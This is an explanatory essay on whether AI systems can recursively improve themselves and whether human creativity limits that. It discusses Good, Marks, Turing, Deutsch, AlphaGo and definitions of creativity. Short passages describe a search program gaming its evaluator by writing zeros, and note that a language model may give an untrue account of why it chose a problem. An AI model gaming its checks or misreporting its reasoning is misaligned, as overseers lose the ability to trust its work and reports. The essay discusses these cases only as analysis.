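# Can AI systems recursively improve their own programs, and is human creativity a limit?

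## What it means for a program to improve itself

In recursive self-improvement, an AI system helps make a better system, which is then better at making the next one. Some researchers expect this to lead to an intelligence explosion, a self-sustaining and accelerating rise in AI capability. Critics such as the computer engineer Robert J. Marks reply that runaway self-improvement is impossible because making a better program takes creativity, which only people supply. This may be called the creativity argument.

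The proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which gave artificial intelligence its name, listed self-improvement as one of seven aspects of the problem (Hall, 2007, *Self-improving AI*). People use the term for several different things, and software has done some of them for decades without a runaway increase in its abilities.

### Good's argument

The classic case for an explosion comes from the British statistician Irving John Good. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, argued roughly as follows:

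1. Call a machine ultraintelligent if it far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Suppose that people build one.
2. Designing machines is one of those intellectual activities.
3. So the ultraintelligent machine could design machines better than itself, those machines could do the same, and an intelligence explosion would follow.

The argument depends mostly on its first step. A machine that beats people at everything also beats them at design, more or less by definition, so a critic has to object at that step. Critics who appeal to creativity accept that design is an intellectual activity, but they add that it is a creative one and conclude that no machine can meet the definition in step one. On this view, a machine might outdo everyone at arithmetic, recall and routine coding and still fall short at design, the one activity that matters here.

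Good himself was not blind to the point. In a remark preserved in organism.earth's collection of quotes from Irving John Good, he gave machines the advantage in speed and accuracy at routine calculation and people the advantage in imagination. He presumably took this for a passing state of affairs, since he also thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. (Nobody did, which counts against his forecasting and leaves the argument where it was.)

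Good's argument assumes a more capable machine than it needs. The machine only has to be better than people at designing AI, even if it is hopeless at poetry and law, so a critic must rule out that narrower machine too. Good also claims more than he has shown. Step three yields a better machine, but it doesn't establish how much better that machine would be or how soon it would arrive, and a series of ever smaller improvements would not amount to an explosion.

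### Evolving programs, language models and agents

Programs that search for better programs long predate today's AI. An evolutionary algorithm searches by making altered copies of candidate solutions and keeping those that score best. Genetic programming is an evolutionary algorithm whose candidates are programs.

Suppose the goal is a program that sorts lists of numbers. The search starts with a hundred random programs, nearly all of them useless. An evaluator, called a fitness function in evolutionary computing, runs each program on a thousand test lists and counts how many pairs of neighbouring numbers end up in the right order. One program moves the largest number to the end of the list, so it scores slightly higher than the rest. Selection discards the low scorers and copies the high ones. Variation then changes the copies at random by deleting an instruction, swapping two, or splicing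 in a piece of another program. Most changes make the program worse, but one might make it repeat its useful step, which would raise its score further. The cycle of evaluation, selection and variation then repeats.

In this loop, an evaluator, normally written by a person, defines what counts as good, and variation is the only source of anything new. No part of the loop contains a concept of sorting. If variation stops producing candidates that score higher, the search stops improving, however long it runs.

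A language model is a different sort of program. Its core is a neural network, a very long calculation containing billions of adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. During training, a fairly short piece of software feeds the network an enormous amount of text, much of it computer code, and adjusts the weights slightly so that the network assigns a higher probability to the fragment that actually comes next. To produce text, the model picks a likely next fragment, adds it to the text so far, and repeats. Developers usually train the model further on tasks with feedback, such as whether the code it wrote runs correctly. Then they freeze it and expect it to perform without further modification. Niu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence*, describe this sequence of training and freezing as the traditional pattern.

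Alan Turing had made a similar proposal in 1950. According to Hall, he estimated that sixty programmers might need fifty years to write an intelligent program directly, and suggested programming a child's mind and educating it instead. A language model's weights are likewise produced by training rather than written line by line, and nobody can improve them much by editing them by hand. Saying that such a system "rewrites its own code" could therefore refer to the ordinary software around the model, the software that trains it, or the weights.

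The scaffold is the ordinary software around the model: the prompts, the tools, the tests, and the division of a task into parts. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) writes the whole system as a pair, $\mathcal{S} = (W, C)$, where $W$ is the frozen weights and $C$ is the changeable code around them. A coding agent is such a system that works on software. The scaffold gives the model a task, the model writes a command (open this file, change that line, run the tests), and the scaffold executes it and returns the result. This repeats until the tests pass or the budget runs out. *When AI builds itself* (2026), from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes a standard exercise in which a coding agent receives a real open-source codebase and a real bug report, and must write a code change that fixes the bug and passes the project's own tests.

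A language model can also generate the variations in an evolutionary loop. The evaluator and the selection rule can stay the same, but the changes now come from a system trained on a great deal of human-written code.

### Four meanings of self-improvement

In the weakest sense, a program improves itself when it improves its output. For example, a coding agent writes a function, runs a test that fails, and corrects the function. Niu and colleagues survey many such techniques, including sampling many answers, taking the consensus, and searching through alternatives, and note that they typically leave no lasting change in the model. The system therefore starts the next task no more capable than before, unless some part of it stores what it learned.

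A program can also rewrite the scaffold around a frozen model. The change persists, so a better search tool or testing routine is available for every later task. According to the short history in *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026), people who build software agents now use "recursive self-improvement" for loops in which the model stays fixed and something external to it improves. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* assumes a maximum quality, $V^*(W)$, that no scaffold the model can construct will exceed. This is plausible, but nobody has measured it. Even with such a ceiling, progress may not be smooth, because a rewritten scaffold may make it possible to reach programs that the earlier one could not, and performance can then jump.

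Training or designing a successor goes deeper because it changes the weights. A model may generate its own training data or grade its own attempts, then learn from the results. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) points out that these improvements persist in the weights but are limited by the quality of the self-generated signal. On a larger scale, AI companies use their current models to help build new ones. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told the Associated Press that people have for years used one generation of models to write code for the systems that create the next (*Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?*, Los Angeles Times, 2026).

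Lastly, a program can get better at making improvements. A new scaffold or model may or may not bring this ability. For example, a chess program could train a successor that plays better chess but is no better at training chess programs, so the successor's stronger play would not help it train the next one. A coding agent is a more promising case because rewriting a scaffold is itself a coding task, so an agent that gets better at coding might also get better at rewriting its scaffold. Experiments are needed to determine whether it does.

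The experiment needs some care, because a system that has had more time or more attempts will often look like a better improver. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026), which concerns robots, sets out a suitable control. Let $I$ be an improver that takes a record of failures $F$ and produces a training procedure, and let $J$ score that procedure by the learner it yields under a fixed budget. Run the improver once with the knowledge it has acquired, $K_1$, and once with its knowledge frozen at an earlier state, $K_0$. The acquired knowledge helps if

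$$J(I^{K_1}(F)) > J(I^{K_0}(F)).$$

In a stricter test, the improver revises itself, again once with the acquired knowledge and once without it. The version revised with the knowledge must outperform both the version revised without it and the original improver, so a revision that changes nothing fails.

Recursive self-improvement, as defined at the start, requires this last ability. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), the loop can run through people, AI agents, automated evaluators and computers together, provided that the improvements from one cycle add to the capacity for the next. A whole laboratory could therefore be the system that improves, rather than a single program that edits itself.

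### A compiler that improves itself once

A compiler can make itself faster without getting better at improving programs. Compilers translate the source code programmers write into instructions a machine can run, and an optimizing compiler looks for a translation that runs faster while doing exactly the same thing. Programmers often write a compiler in the language it translates, so it can compile its own source code.

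Suppose programmers add new optimizations to a compiler's source code. The old compiler translates that source into a program, A. A can apply the new optimizations to other programs, but its own instructions came from the old compiler, so A itself runs slowly. A then compiles the same source and produces B, which follows the same logic as A but runs, say, 30% faster because its instructions are better optimized. A program has made a faster version of itself. Next, B compiles the source and produces C. Since A and B follow the same logic, they give the same output for the same input, so C is identical to B, and further rounds would produce the same program again.

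Real compilers do this. The default build of GCC, a widely used free compiler, runs through these three stages, and GCC's *Makefile Targets* page says the last two results should match. A difference between them suggests that something has gone wrong. The size of the gain is also realistic. LLVM, the project that develops the Clang compiler, reports that users have cut compile times by 20% by rebuilding Clang with a record of how it behaves in use.

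Yudkowsky (2008), in *Sustained Strong Recursion*, compares the self-optimizing compiler to a man who earns $100,000 a year, buys a single bond that pays $500 a year, and thinks he has discovered compound interest. His income rises to $100,500 and stays there because he spends the interest. To get exponential growth, he would have to keep reinvesting it. Yudkowsky's test for a real feedback loop is to add something from outside and see how it affects later growth. With a processor twice as fast, the compiler would finish sooner but produce the same program.

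Speed would feed back a little if the compiler searched for optimizations until a time limit expired, because a faster compiler would find more of them. If the first gain were 30 percentage points and each gain led to another one-fifth its size, the gains would be 30, 6, 1.2 and so on, and their total would never exceed 37.5 points. An explosion would require returns that do not shrink in this way.

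A compiler that optimizes its own code stops improving once it has applied all the optimizations people devised for it. A defender of the creativity argument could fairly cite this as an example of human creativity setting the limit. But it is poor evidence about programs that are free to change their own logic. A compiler must preserve the behaviour of whatever it translates, so its design rules out any new idea about what a compiler should do. Unlike an evolutionary algorithm, it has no source of variation.

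### Three questions to keep apart

Compilers already improve programs in a basic sense when they optimize code. It is still an open question whether a program can find improvements that its programmers did not build into it, and keep finding them.

Whether programs can improve themselves without people is a separate question, and it is harder to answer because people define "recursive self-improvement" differently. The Los Angeles Times article reports that some leading AI companies count any AI feedback on model improvement, while others reserve the term for fully autonomous work. Yang, a researcher cited by Der Spiegel (2026), does not apply it to current systems, partly because people still decide which part of the code the AI should improve. Two observers could therefore agree on the facts about a laboratory and still disagree about whether recursive self-improvement is happening there.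 *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* sensibly proposes stating how much people are involved and in which parts of the work. The term need not require AI to run supporting infrastructure such as power stations.

Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, told the Associated Press that the work of improving AI gets faster as AI does more of it, because AI operates much more quickly than people do. Speed alone may not be enough for unlimited improvement, though. Hall points out that a human-level intelligence might build its equal, which might build another, without any of them being able to improve without limit. Running the same mind a thousand times faster would get a lot more done but might not raise the limit on what it could achieve. Hall concedes that half a century of failed attempts supports the critics who call the belief in unlimited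 self-improvement the "bootstrap fallacy". He nevertheless disagrees with them, because the scientific community as a whole seems to learn without any fixed limit, and a machine as capable as one scientist could presumably be copied to form a community.

Whether a process can improve a program without people is a separate question from whether the improvement accelerates. A fully automatic process can stall, as the compiler does, and a process that involves people can accelerate as long as the machines' share of the work is what limits its speed. The creativity argument is that the process needs people and therefore cannot accelerate, but the second claim doesn't follow from the first without further argument.

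## The argument that better programs need human creativity

Robert J. Marks put the creativity argument in its plainest form in *Pursuit of the AI Singularity Is Modern Alchemy*, a short article published by Mind Matters News in September 2019. Marks is a professor of electrical and computer engineering at Baylor University and was the first president of the Neural Networks Council of the IEEE, the engineers' professional body, so he criticises the field as an insider. He also directs the Walter Bradley Center for Natural and Artificial Intelligence, which publishes Mind Matters. A note at the foot of Mind Matters' *Can AI Really Evolve into Superintelligence All by Itself?* (2020) describes the Center's purpose as explaining AI's benefits and challenges in light of "the enduring truth of human exceptionalism".

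The "AI singularity" of his title is another name for the intelligence explosion. Isaac Newton wrote over a million words on alchemy, and Marks thinks that some very good computer scientists are now making the same kind of mistake. He does not number his premises, but they run as follows:

1. Writing a better program takes creativity.
2. A computer does only what its programmers programmed it to do.
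3. So any creativity in a program's output is the programmer's.
4. Attempts to evolve better software have failed.
5. So AI will not write ever better AI.

### How Marks defends it

Marks says that a computer would be creative if it did something its programmers had not programmed it to do, and he sees the apparent examples as mimicry. A program writes the code behind a page of Google search results, but it only produces the kind of page its programmers designed it to produce. A program trained on Bach writes music like Bach's. A program trained on classic paintings produced a portrait that sold at auction for $432,500, and Marks would bet heavily, though he admits he doesn't know, that its training pictures included no Picasso or Pollock.

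The hardest example for Marks is AlphaGo, the Go program that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016 and played at least one move that astonished expert onlookers. Marks replies that AlphaGo did what its programmers built it to do, which was play Go. It could not explain the game to anyone or answer a question about whether it plays canasta. He also argues that a surprising result need not be creative. People are surprised to learn from a search engine that a group of ferrets is called a business, but nobody considers the search engine creative.

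He also cites authorities, though some support him more than others. Gregory Chirikjian, a roboticist, says that AI will never show any form of creativity. Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, says only that machines will "enrich and augment our creativity" and that the human drive to create will stay central, which doesn't rule out creative machines.

Marks gives only one sentence to a more important figure, the Oxford mathematical physicist Roger Penrose, citing *The Emperor's New Mind* as a forceful statement of the same view. Penrose's actual claim is narrower. He argues from Gödel's incompleteness theorem that mathematicians can see the truth of statements that no fixed set of rules would let them prove, and concludes that mathematical understanding is not a computation. He then has to suppose that the brain uses undiscovered physics. Marks needs a claim of this kind, because if a brain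 is also a mechanism that does what its structure and history make it do, the observation that computers do what their programs make them do doesn't distinguish computers from people.

Marks's book *Non-Computable You* (2022) makes this commitment explicit. It argues that computers can only run algorithms, that some mathematical problems cannot be solved by any algorithm, and that some human capacities, including creativity, understanding and sentience, are also non-algorithmic. If so, faster machines and more data would not give computers these capacities. This claim is much stronger than the article's and easier to dispute. The existence of uncomputable problems does not show that people can solve them. Turing proved that no program can determine, for every possible program, whether that program will eventually stop, but no person is known to be able to do this either.

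### Lovelace's objection and Turing's reply

The idea that a computer does only what its programmers tell it to is older than electronic computers. In 1843 Ada Lovelace published a translation of an article about the Analytical Engine, the mechanical general-purpose computer that Charles Babbage designed and never finished, along with long notes of her own. In the last note she wrote that the Engine has "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and can do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". In another she suggested that it might compose elaborate music, if someone could express the relations between musical sounds in a form it could work on. So she would probably not have thought that a computer-written fugue refuted her claim.

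Alan Turing replied in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) that Lovelace was describing the machine she knew about, a point he took from the physicist Douglas Hartree. She had no evidence that a machine could originate anything, but that did not show that none ever could. Turing then considered two more precise versions of her remark.

One form of this argument is that a machine can never do anything really new. Turing asked who can be certain that his own original work did not simply come from what he was taught or from following well-known general principles. If such work doesn't count as new, most people may never do anything new either.

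The other is that a machine can never take us by surprise. Turing said that machines surprised him all the time, mostly because he had worked out what to expect from them hurriedly and badly. He foresaw the answer Marks would give, that the machine deserves no credit for the surprise, and did not claim to have settled the dispute. His more useful point was that people find the objection convincing because they assume that a mind that knows a fact also knows all its consequences. Someone who knows a program's rules may still have to do a great deal of work to find out what it will produce.

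Marks is right that surprise doesn't prove creativity, since a pair of dice can surprise people too. But a search engine finding the word for a group of ferrets is a poor comparison for AlphaGo, because someone had already written that word down. AlphaGo played moves that nobody had written down for that game, and its programmers did not play well enough to have found them.

Turing came back to Lovelace near the end of the paper, with a comparison that anticipates the whole argument about explosions. One could say that a person puts an idea into a machine, the machine responds, and then it falls quiet, like a piano string after the hammer strikes it. Or the machine could be like an atomic pile. Below a certain size, a neutron from outside causes a disturbance that dies away, and above that size the disturbance keeps growing. In the same way, suppose that each idea leads on average to $k$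 further ideas. If $k$ is less than 1, one idea from outside produces

$$1 + k + k^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-k}$$

ideas in total, counting itself. That comes to two ideas if $k = 0.5$ and ten if $k = 0.9$. If $k$ is 1 or more, the total has no limit. (The self-optimizing compiler, with each gain a fifth the size of the last, is a case of $k = 0.2$.) Turing thought that most human minds were below the critical size and a few above it, and asked whether anyone could make a machine that was above it.

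He had no proof that anyone could, but he proposed to try by educating a child machine. He noted that the teacher of such a machine will often be largely ignorant of what is going on inside it. That describes language models fairly well, since their programmers mostly cannot read what training has produced. It also weakens the inference from "people programmed it" to "people supplied whatever is in it".

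### Why AlphaGo is a problem for the conclusion

Marks holds that AlphaGo became better at Go than any of its programmers without showing creativity, because they intended it to play Go. By the same definition, a program that was intended to write better AI, and did so, would show no creativity. The better AI would still exist, and it could go on to write the next one. If creativity means doing what nobody programmed the machine to do, Marks has given no reason to think that improving AI requires it.

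To repair the argument, he would need a reason why designing AI is unlike playing Go. A decent candidate is that nobody has a fixed rule for deciding which of two AI designs is more intelligent in general. Go has a fixed rule for who has won, so a program can play itself millions of times and learn from the results.

Eric Holloway, who has written with Marks on the limits of evolutionary algorithms, makes a similar argument in the 2020 Mind Matters article. He was responding to a program that evolved machine-learning methods. It started from 100 random combinations of mathematical operations and tested them on simple tasks, such as telling a picture of a cat from one of a truck. The program rediscovered several classic techniques, including neural networks. But Holloway thinks such searches find "quick hacks instead of fundamental insights", because they optimize for a score, and a score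 stops measuring what people care about once something optimizes for it.

The search for a sorting program, which scored candidates on whether neighbouring pairs were in order, illustrates Holloway's point. A program that overwrites the list with zeros gets full marks, since no zero is larger than the next one, but it doesn't sort the list. A person notices this and fixes the evaluator. Holloway concludes that people have to stay involved because they are the only known source of fundamental insights.

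He also argues that small steps may not lead to a better program. In the word ladder game, players turn one word into another by changing one letter at a time, and every step must be a real word. CAT becomes COT, then COG, then DOG. Nobody can get from TRANSMUTATION to PERAMBULATION this way, because the words in between don't exist. Likewise, a better program may be many changes away from the current one, with no working program in between. This seems right about searches that make small random changes, but it applies less to searches that can propose an entirely new program.

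Some of Holloway's evidence doesn't fully support his conclusion. He cites an experiment by Brian Woolley and Kenneth Stanley, who combined human judgement with novelty search, a method that favours candidates for being different from earlier ones. The combination found simpler solutions than the fully automatic methods did, and found them faster. This shows that people helped the search a lot, but it doesn't show that the search needed them. "The only known source" also describes the evidence in 2020, and new evidence could change that.

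### Deutsch's view that creativity is an unwritten program

The physicist David Deutsch, who founded the theory of quantum computing, agrees with Marks that today's programs have no creativity. But he thinks that a creative program is possible and that people are using the wrong method to build one. His view is roughly comparable to an explanation of why alchemists failed to turn lead into gold. They used chemical methods, which cannot change the nucleus of an atom, but physicists have since made tiny amounts of gold from lead in particle accelerators.

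The argument that computers could be creative comes from the theory of computation. Deutsch argued in *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019) that all thinking is a form of computation, and that any computer with a universal set of basic operations can emulate any other. So if a brain can be creative, a computer with enough speed and memory can be too, given the right program. In *David Deutsch*, recorded by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he defended this against the idea that love or mathematical insight needs special biological hardware. If some part of the brain were such hardware, it would still communicate with the rest through electrical signals and chemicals. An artificial device that computed the same signals and released the same chemicals could replace it, and the rest of the brain would work as before. Penrose would say that no device could compute those signals. So they disagree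 about whether the physics of the brain is computable, and there is little in known physics to support Penrose's view.

Deutsch uses "artificial general intelligence", or AGI, to mean a program that can think as people do, by creating explanations. He follows the philosopher Karl Popper in holding that people learn by guessing and then criticising their guesses. A child who watches an adult cut a groove in a piece of wood and gather kindling has to guess what each action is for, because copying the movements alone won't produce a fire. Statistical updating, which raises or lowers confidence in hypotheses as evidence comes in, can only choose among guesses that somebody has already made.

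The guesses correspond to variation in an evolutionary algorithm and the criticism to its evaluator, but Deutsch argues that the evaluator cannot be fixed in advance. A chess program searches for checkmate, and he says that every advance in computer chess since Turing's first design of 1948 came from narrowing the search to the moves most likely to lead there. A person can decide mid-game that playing an interesting game is better than winning, or can invent another game. For Deutsch, objectives are themselves ideas, which a thinker creates and revises while thinking. He concludes that building an AGI will require giving up the technique of defining a testable objective and training a program to meet it, which is how developers train language models.

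On Deutsch's account, behaviour can also be impressive without being creative. Patel raised the case of a cat that works out, without ever having seen it done, that it can open a door by climbing onto a counter and jumping on the handle. Deutsch replied that a wolf chasing a rabbit also runs through a pattern of trees it has never seen before. In his view, the wolf's genes contain an enormously sophisticated program for turning new circumstances into suitable behaviour, and the next wolf in those circumstances would do the same. He thinks telling a story by the campfire takes far less sophistication but does require creativity. The risk in this argument is that no behaviour will ever count as creative, because it can always be attributed to a sophisticated program. Since Deutsch thinks creativity is itself a program, he needs to explain the difference, and he says openly that nobody has an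 explanation.

A further difficulty comes from Deutsch's own essay. Biological evolution produced human creativity without any theory of creativity, and this is the only known case of thought arising. Deutsch considers whether people could evolve an AGI from simpler programs in a virtual world, and his main objection is that this would cause vast suffering, not that it couldn't work. So it seems possible to produce a creative program without understanding it, perhaps by a search that was selecting for something else.

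### What Deutsch has said since 2025

In *David Deutsch*, Sana's podcast interview of September 2025, Deutsch kept to this position after several years of progress in language models. He uses them, and guesses that he writes about twice as fast as before. He thinks they are going in a great direction, but "almost the opposite" of the direction of AGI. He said that chess engines, language models and brains are all equivalent as hardware, and that AGI is the one kind of program that people do not understand even in principle. When the interviewers asked what a sign of progress would look like, he said that somebody would publish a theory explaining what general intelligence is, and that the sign would not be in a machine.

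Deutsch doesn't expect an explosion even then. An AGI would be a person, he says, and the world already has billions of people, most of whose creativity goes to waste. He also argues that copies of one AGI would have the same ideas and compete for the same work, and that people could use the same fast computers that the AGI runs on. When the interviewers pushed back, he accepted that a pure mathematician who thought ten times as fast would get ten times as much thinking done, but an astronomer who needed three years of satellite data would still have to wait three years. His point about shared hardware seems weak until someone can speed up the brain, because a person with a faster computer still reads and thinks at the old speed. But he also questions whether creative machines would bring runaway progress at all, which Marks never does. Deutsch thinks our ancestors were capable of creative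 thought for hundreds of thousands of years and invented almost nothing, because they used that ability to learn and preserve their traditions.

On 24 September, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, got Deutsch to say what would change his mind about a machine. Altman was at the Berlin headquarters of the publisher Axel Springer when his host, Mathias Döpfner, connected Deutsch by video from Oxford, according to Telecom Live's *Would that be enough to convince you*. Altman asked Deutsch to imagine that a future model, GPT-8, had worked out quantum gravity, the missing theory that would reconcile gravity with quantum mechanics. In Altman's scenario, Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says GPT-8 will be true AGI* reports, the model could also tell the story of how it did it, what problems it had been thinking about and "why it decided to work on that". Altman asked whether that would be enough,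 and Deutsch answered, "I think it would, yes," according to SlashGear's *OpenAI CEO Questions Whether This Is The Ultimate Test For True AGI*.

Deutsch cares about a model's story of why it chose a problem. The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts* quotes his explanation that human thinking does not mechanically turn motivations into actions: "It is primarily about choosing motivations." Windows Central's objection that a model could solve quantum gravity and still be poor at other subjects misses this point. A better objection is that a language model can write a convincing account of its choice whether or not the account is true, so someone would have to check it against what the model actually did.

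The question he answered for Altman was different from the one he had answered for Sana three weeks before, so his answers are less inconsistent than they may look. He has long thought that people would recognize an AGI when they saw one, but that being able to recognize it would not help them build it. Still, GPT-8 would presumably be trained to meet testable objectives. If it passed, he would have to accept that this method can produce a creative program after all.

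Some people who build AI systems also think these systems lack an important kind of creativity. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, uses an "Einstein test" of whether a model could rediscover relativity given only the evidence that Einstein had (Albergotti, 2026, *Demis Hassabis on the link between AI for art*). Today's models would probably fail. But Hassabis treats the missing creativity as something for researchers to find, so his view is closer to Deutsch's than to Marks's, and he is more hopeful than either of them about achieving it by building on existing systems.

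| Question | Marks | Deutsch |
|---|---|---|
| Is creativity computable? | No | Yes, like all thinking |
| Can a machine have it? | No | Yes, with a program that nobody yet knows how to write |
| Do existing programs have it? | No | No |
| What evidence would count against the view? | A program that did something outside what its programmers intended, such as one trained on Bach that wrote like Stravinsky | A model that solved quantum gravity and could explain why it chose the problem |

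The entries in the last row would weaken Marks's and Deutsch's positions to different degrees. A Bach program that wrote like Stravinsky would contradict Marks's claim that no machine can be creative. Success by GPT-8 would refute Deutsch's prediction about training methods but confirm his belief that creativity is computable.

### Which evidence bears on which premise

- *A better program takes creativity.* Programs that have improved other programs, or rewritten their own code, test this directly. If a search with an ordinary evaluator can keep finding better AI designs, the premise is false in the sense the argument needs.
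- *A computer does only what its programmers programmed it to do.* Theorems about computation bear on whether this limits what a program can find. So do studies of whether language models have ideas that experts judge to be original.
- *Any creativity in the output is the programmer's.* This depends on what counts as creative and on how to divide the credit among the programmers, the people who wrote the training data and the machine.
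- *Attempts to evolve better software have failed.* The record of genetic programming tests this, including the stagnation that the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy surveyed. So do newer searches in which a language model proposes the changes.
- *AI will not write ever better AI.* The most direct evidence is how much of AI research people still have to direct, and whether that share is shrinking. If some human part remains, the effect on the speed of progress depends on how large it is and how long it lasts.

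## What counts as creative, and who gets the credit

Marks and his critics agree about what AlphaGo did in 2016 but disagree about whether it was creative, partly because they define creativity differently and partly because they use different rules for giving credit.

AlphaGo astonished onlookers with move 37 in the second game of its match against Lee Sedol. It placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge of the board, a kind of move that professionals thought gave away too much territory. Some commentators took it for a mistake, but AlphaGo won the game.

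AlphaGo looked ahead using a search guided by two neural networks. One was first trained on about 30 million positions from human games and suggested plausible moves. The other was trained on games AlphaGo played against itself and estimated who would win from a given position. According to DeepMind, which built AlphaGo, the program calculated a chance of about one in 10,000 that a human would play move 37. So it did not find the move by copying what people usually do.

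A year later DeepMind removed the human games from training. AlphaZero started with the rules of a game and a network that played at random. In each position a search looked ahead and usually found a better move than the network's first suggestion. AlphaZero trained the network to predict the search's choices and the game's result, which made the next search stronger, and repeated the process. DeepMind reported that within 24 hours AlphaZero played chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi better than any person.

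### Boden's definition

The cognitive scientist Margaret Boden defined a creative idea as one that is new, surprising and valuable. It may be new in history or new only to the person who has it. A mind can reach such ideas by combining familiar ones, by exploring what an accepted way of thinking allows, or by transforming that way of thinking to allow ideas that were previously unthinkable. Exploration can be a major achievement. *Why Greatness Cannot Be Interpolated* (Budd and Scarfe, 2026) quotes Boden's remark that Nobel Prizes reward ingenious problem solving within a field, not scientific revolutions.

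By this definition, move 37 was an example of exploratory creativity. The case for calling AlphaZero creative is slightly stronger, because it had no human games to start from.

The psychologist Mark Runco thinks Boden's definition leaves too much out because it is based mainly on the result. He accepts that AI systems have produced new and effective things, but he calls them "pseudo-creativity" unless they express the system's own motives and the system meant to make them. Budd and Scarfe reply that a jet flies by a very different process from an albatross, and nobody calls that pseudo-flight.

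Budd and Scarfe still require a creative work to originate in its creator, which means the creator's way of working must systematically produce that sort of thing. A monkey that typed *Hamlet* would fail this test, because with slightly different luck it would have typed nonsense. When a chocolate bar melted in the engineer Percy Spencer's pocket near a radar set in 1945, he understood why and invented the microwave oven. He passes because he would presumably have drawn the same conclusion on another day. AlphaGo resembles Spencer in this respect, since it found strong moves game after game. But Budd and Scarfe also require the creator to understand the ideas it builds on, and it is much harder to say whether AlphaGo did.

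### Doing what nobody programmed

Marks defines a creative program as one that does something it was not programmed to do, and his own research is a good test of that definition. Under a contract from the US Office of Naval Research, he and Ben Thompson of Penn State simulated a swarm of prey, called dweebs, in a closed room with predators called bullies. An evolutionary algorithm searched for rules of movement that would keep the last dweeb alive as long as possible. In the winning strategy, one dweeb led all the bullies in circles while the other dweebs huddled in a corner, and when the bullies killed it, another took its place.

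Nobody had written self-sacrifice into the code, and the result surprised Marks completely. But in *Machines with Minds?*, an excerpt from *Non-Computable You*, he denies that it was creative, because the program had done its job of sorting through strategies and picking the best. He would have been impressed if some dweebs had started killing lone bullies, but he says this will never happen because the code gives dweebs no way to kill.

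If creativity means acting outside one's possible range, nothing is creative, because code limits what a program can do just as anatomy limits what a person can do.

If Marks instead means that a creative program does something its programmers did not intend, programs have met that standard many times. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* collects anecdotes from researchers whose evolving programs did things they had not expected or intended. Marks responded to it in 2018 in *Computers can develop creative solutions on their own!*. One of the collection's examples was a simulated six-legged bug that walked on its elbows when upside down. Marks pointed out that the programmers had asked for ways of walking and had got one. He would have called it creative if the bug had learned to jump a chasm as wide as its body length without being programmed to do so.

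His answer works less well for an example that Boden used. In 2002 Jon Bird and Paul Layzell set an evolutionary algorithm to configure an electronic circuit as an oscillator, which generates a regularly repeating signal. One of the resulting circuits picked up signals from nearby computers instead of generating its own, using the tracks on its circuit board as an aerial. Budd and Scarfe cite this in support of Boden's reply to Lovelace, that people can order a system to do a task and let it change itself as it works out how. Bird and Layzell had not asked for a radio or supplied an aerial. Marks could still say that they had asked for a repeating signal and got one, but then "what it was programmed to do" would include any result that scores well.

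The same thing happens with his other examples. Marks wrote that AlphaGo would pass if, without extra programming, it beat all comers at Parcheesi or engaged Lee Sedol in trash talk. A chatbot can now trash-talk and explain the rules of Go. Marks could fairly answer that its developers trained it to produce text, but that answer would also cover any program the chatbot might write, because programs are text.

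### The Lovelace test

Marks often appeals to a more formal standard. Bringsjord, Bello and Ferrucci (2001), in *Creativity, the Turing Test, and the (Better) Lovelace Test*, complained that Turing's test, in which a machine has to pass for a person in conversation, rewards programmers for trickery. They proposed a different test and named it after Lovelace. Let $A$ be an artificial agent, $H$ its human designer and $o$ an output. $A$ passes if and only if:

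1. $A$ outputs $o$.
2. $A$ does so through processes it can repeat, and not through a fluke hardware error.
3. $H$, or someone with $H$'s knowledge and resources, cannot explain how $A$ produced $o$.

The third condition depends on the designer as much as on the machine. A program could pass at first and fail later because its designer had worked out how it produced its output. According to R&D World, the computer scientist Mark Riedl objected that the test sets no clear or measurable parameters. In his replacement, Lovelace 2.0, an evaluator sets constraints, such as a story with a particular ending, and checks whether the output meets them. This test is easier to run, but it no longer requires that the designer be unable to explain the output, which was the original test's evidence that the idea came from the machine.

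Neural networks create a worse difficulty because their developers often cannot explain a particular output. Selmer Bringsjord, the philosopher and computer scientist who led the 2001 work, told Marks in Mind Matters' *Thinking Machines?* (2020) that machine learning had made an update necessary. He would now ask whether the output baffles an ideal observer, someone with complete knowledge of everything that went into the system.

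Such an observer could replay AlphaGo's calculation one multiplication at a time. If the replay counts as an explanation, no program on an ordinary computer can ever pass. If it doesn't, because billions of multiplications don't explain why AlphaGo placed a stone where it did, then AlphaGo probably passes. Bringsjord remarks that neuroscientists have no idea how John Updike's brain produced a page of his writing. But an ideal observer of the brain might replay that process too, unless Penrose is right that the brain does something no computer can.

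Bringsjord has a separate argument against AlphaGo. In the interview's second part, also published by Mind Matters in 2020, he says Go is an easy problem in principle because a simple algorithm that tried every possible continuation could play it perfectly on a fast enough machine. People can therefore define exactly what AlphaGo approximates, even if they can't follow how it does so. Nobody has an algorithm for writing a novel like Flannery O'Connor's, and a good machine-written novel would get his attention, once someone had checked it for stored passages.

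This seems to confuse recognizing a solution with finding one. A simple algorithm can also find any mathematical proof up to a given length, by checking whether each string of symbols up to that length is a valid proof. Mathematicians still get credit for their proofs, since there are far too many strings for anyone to check. The same is true of Go, which has about $10^{170}$ legal positions.

Bringsjord and Marks also disagree about what would be enough. When Marks suggested that AlphaGo would be creative if it played checkers without additional programming, Bringsjord called this mere problem solving. He ranked it below "MacGyver creativity", in which a machine uses something people made for one purpose to do something completely different, and he ranked MacGyver creativity below true origination. He knew of no machine that had shown even MacGyver creativity, but the circuit that used its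 wiring as an aerial looks like a fairly good example.

| Case | Marks | Boden | Lovelace test, as worded in 2001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo's move 37 | Not creative, because its programmers trained it to play Go | Creative, as exploration | Arguably passes, though Bringsjord says Go is too easy to count |
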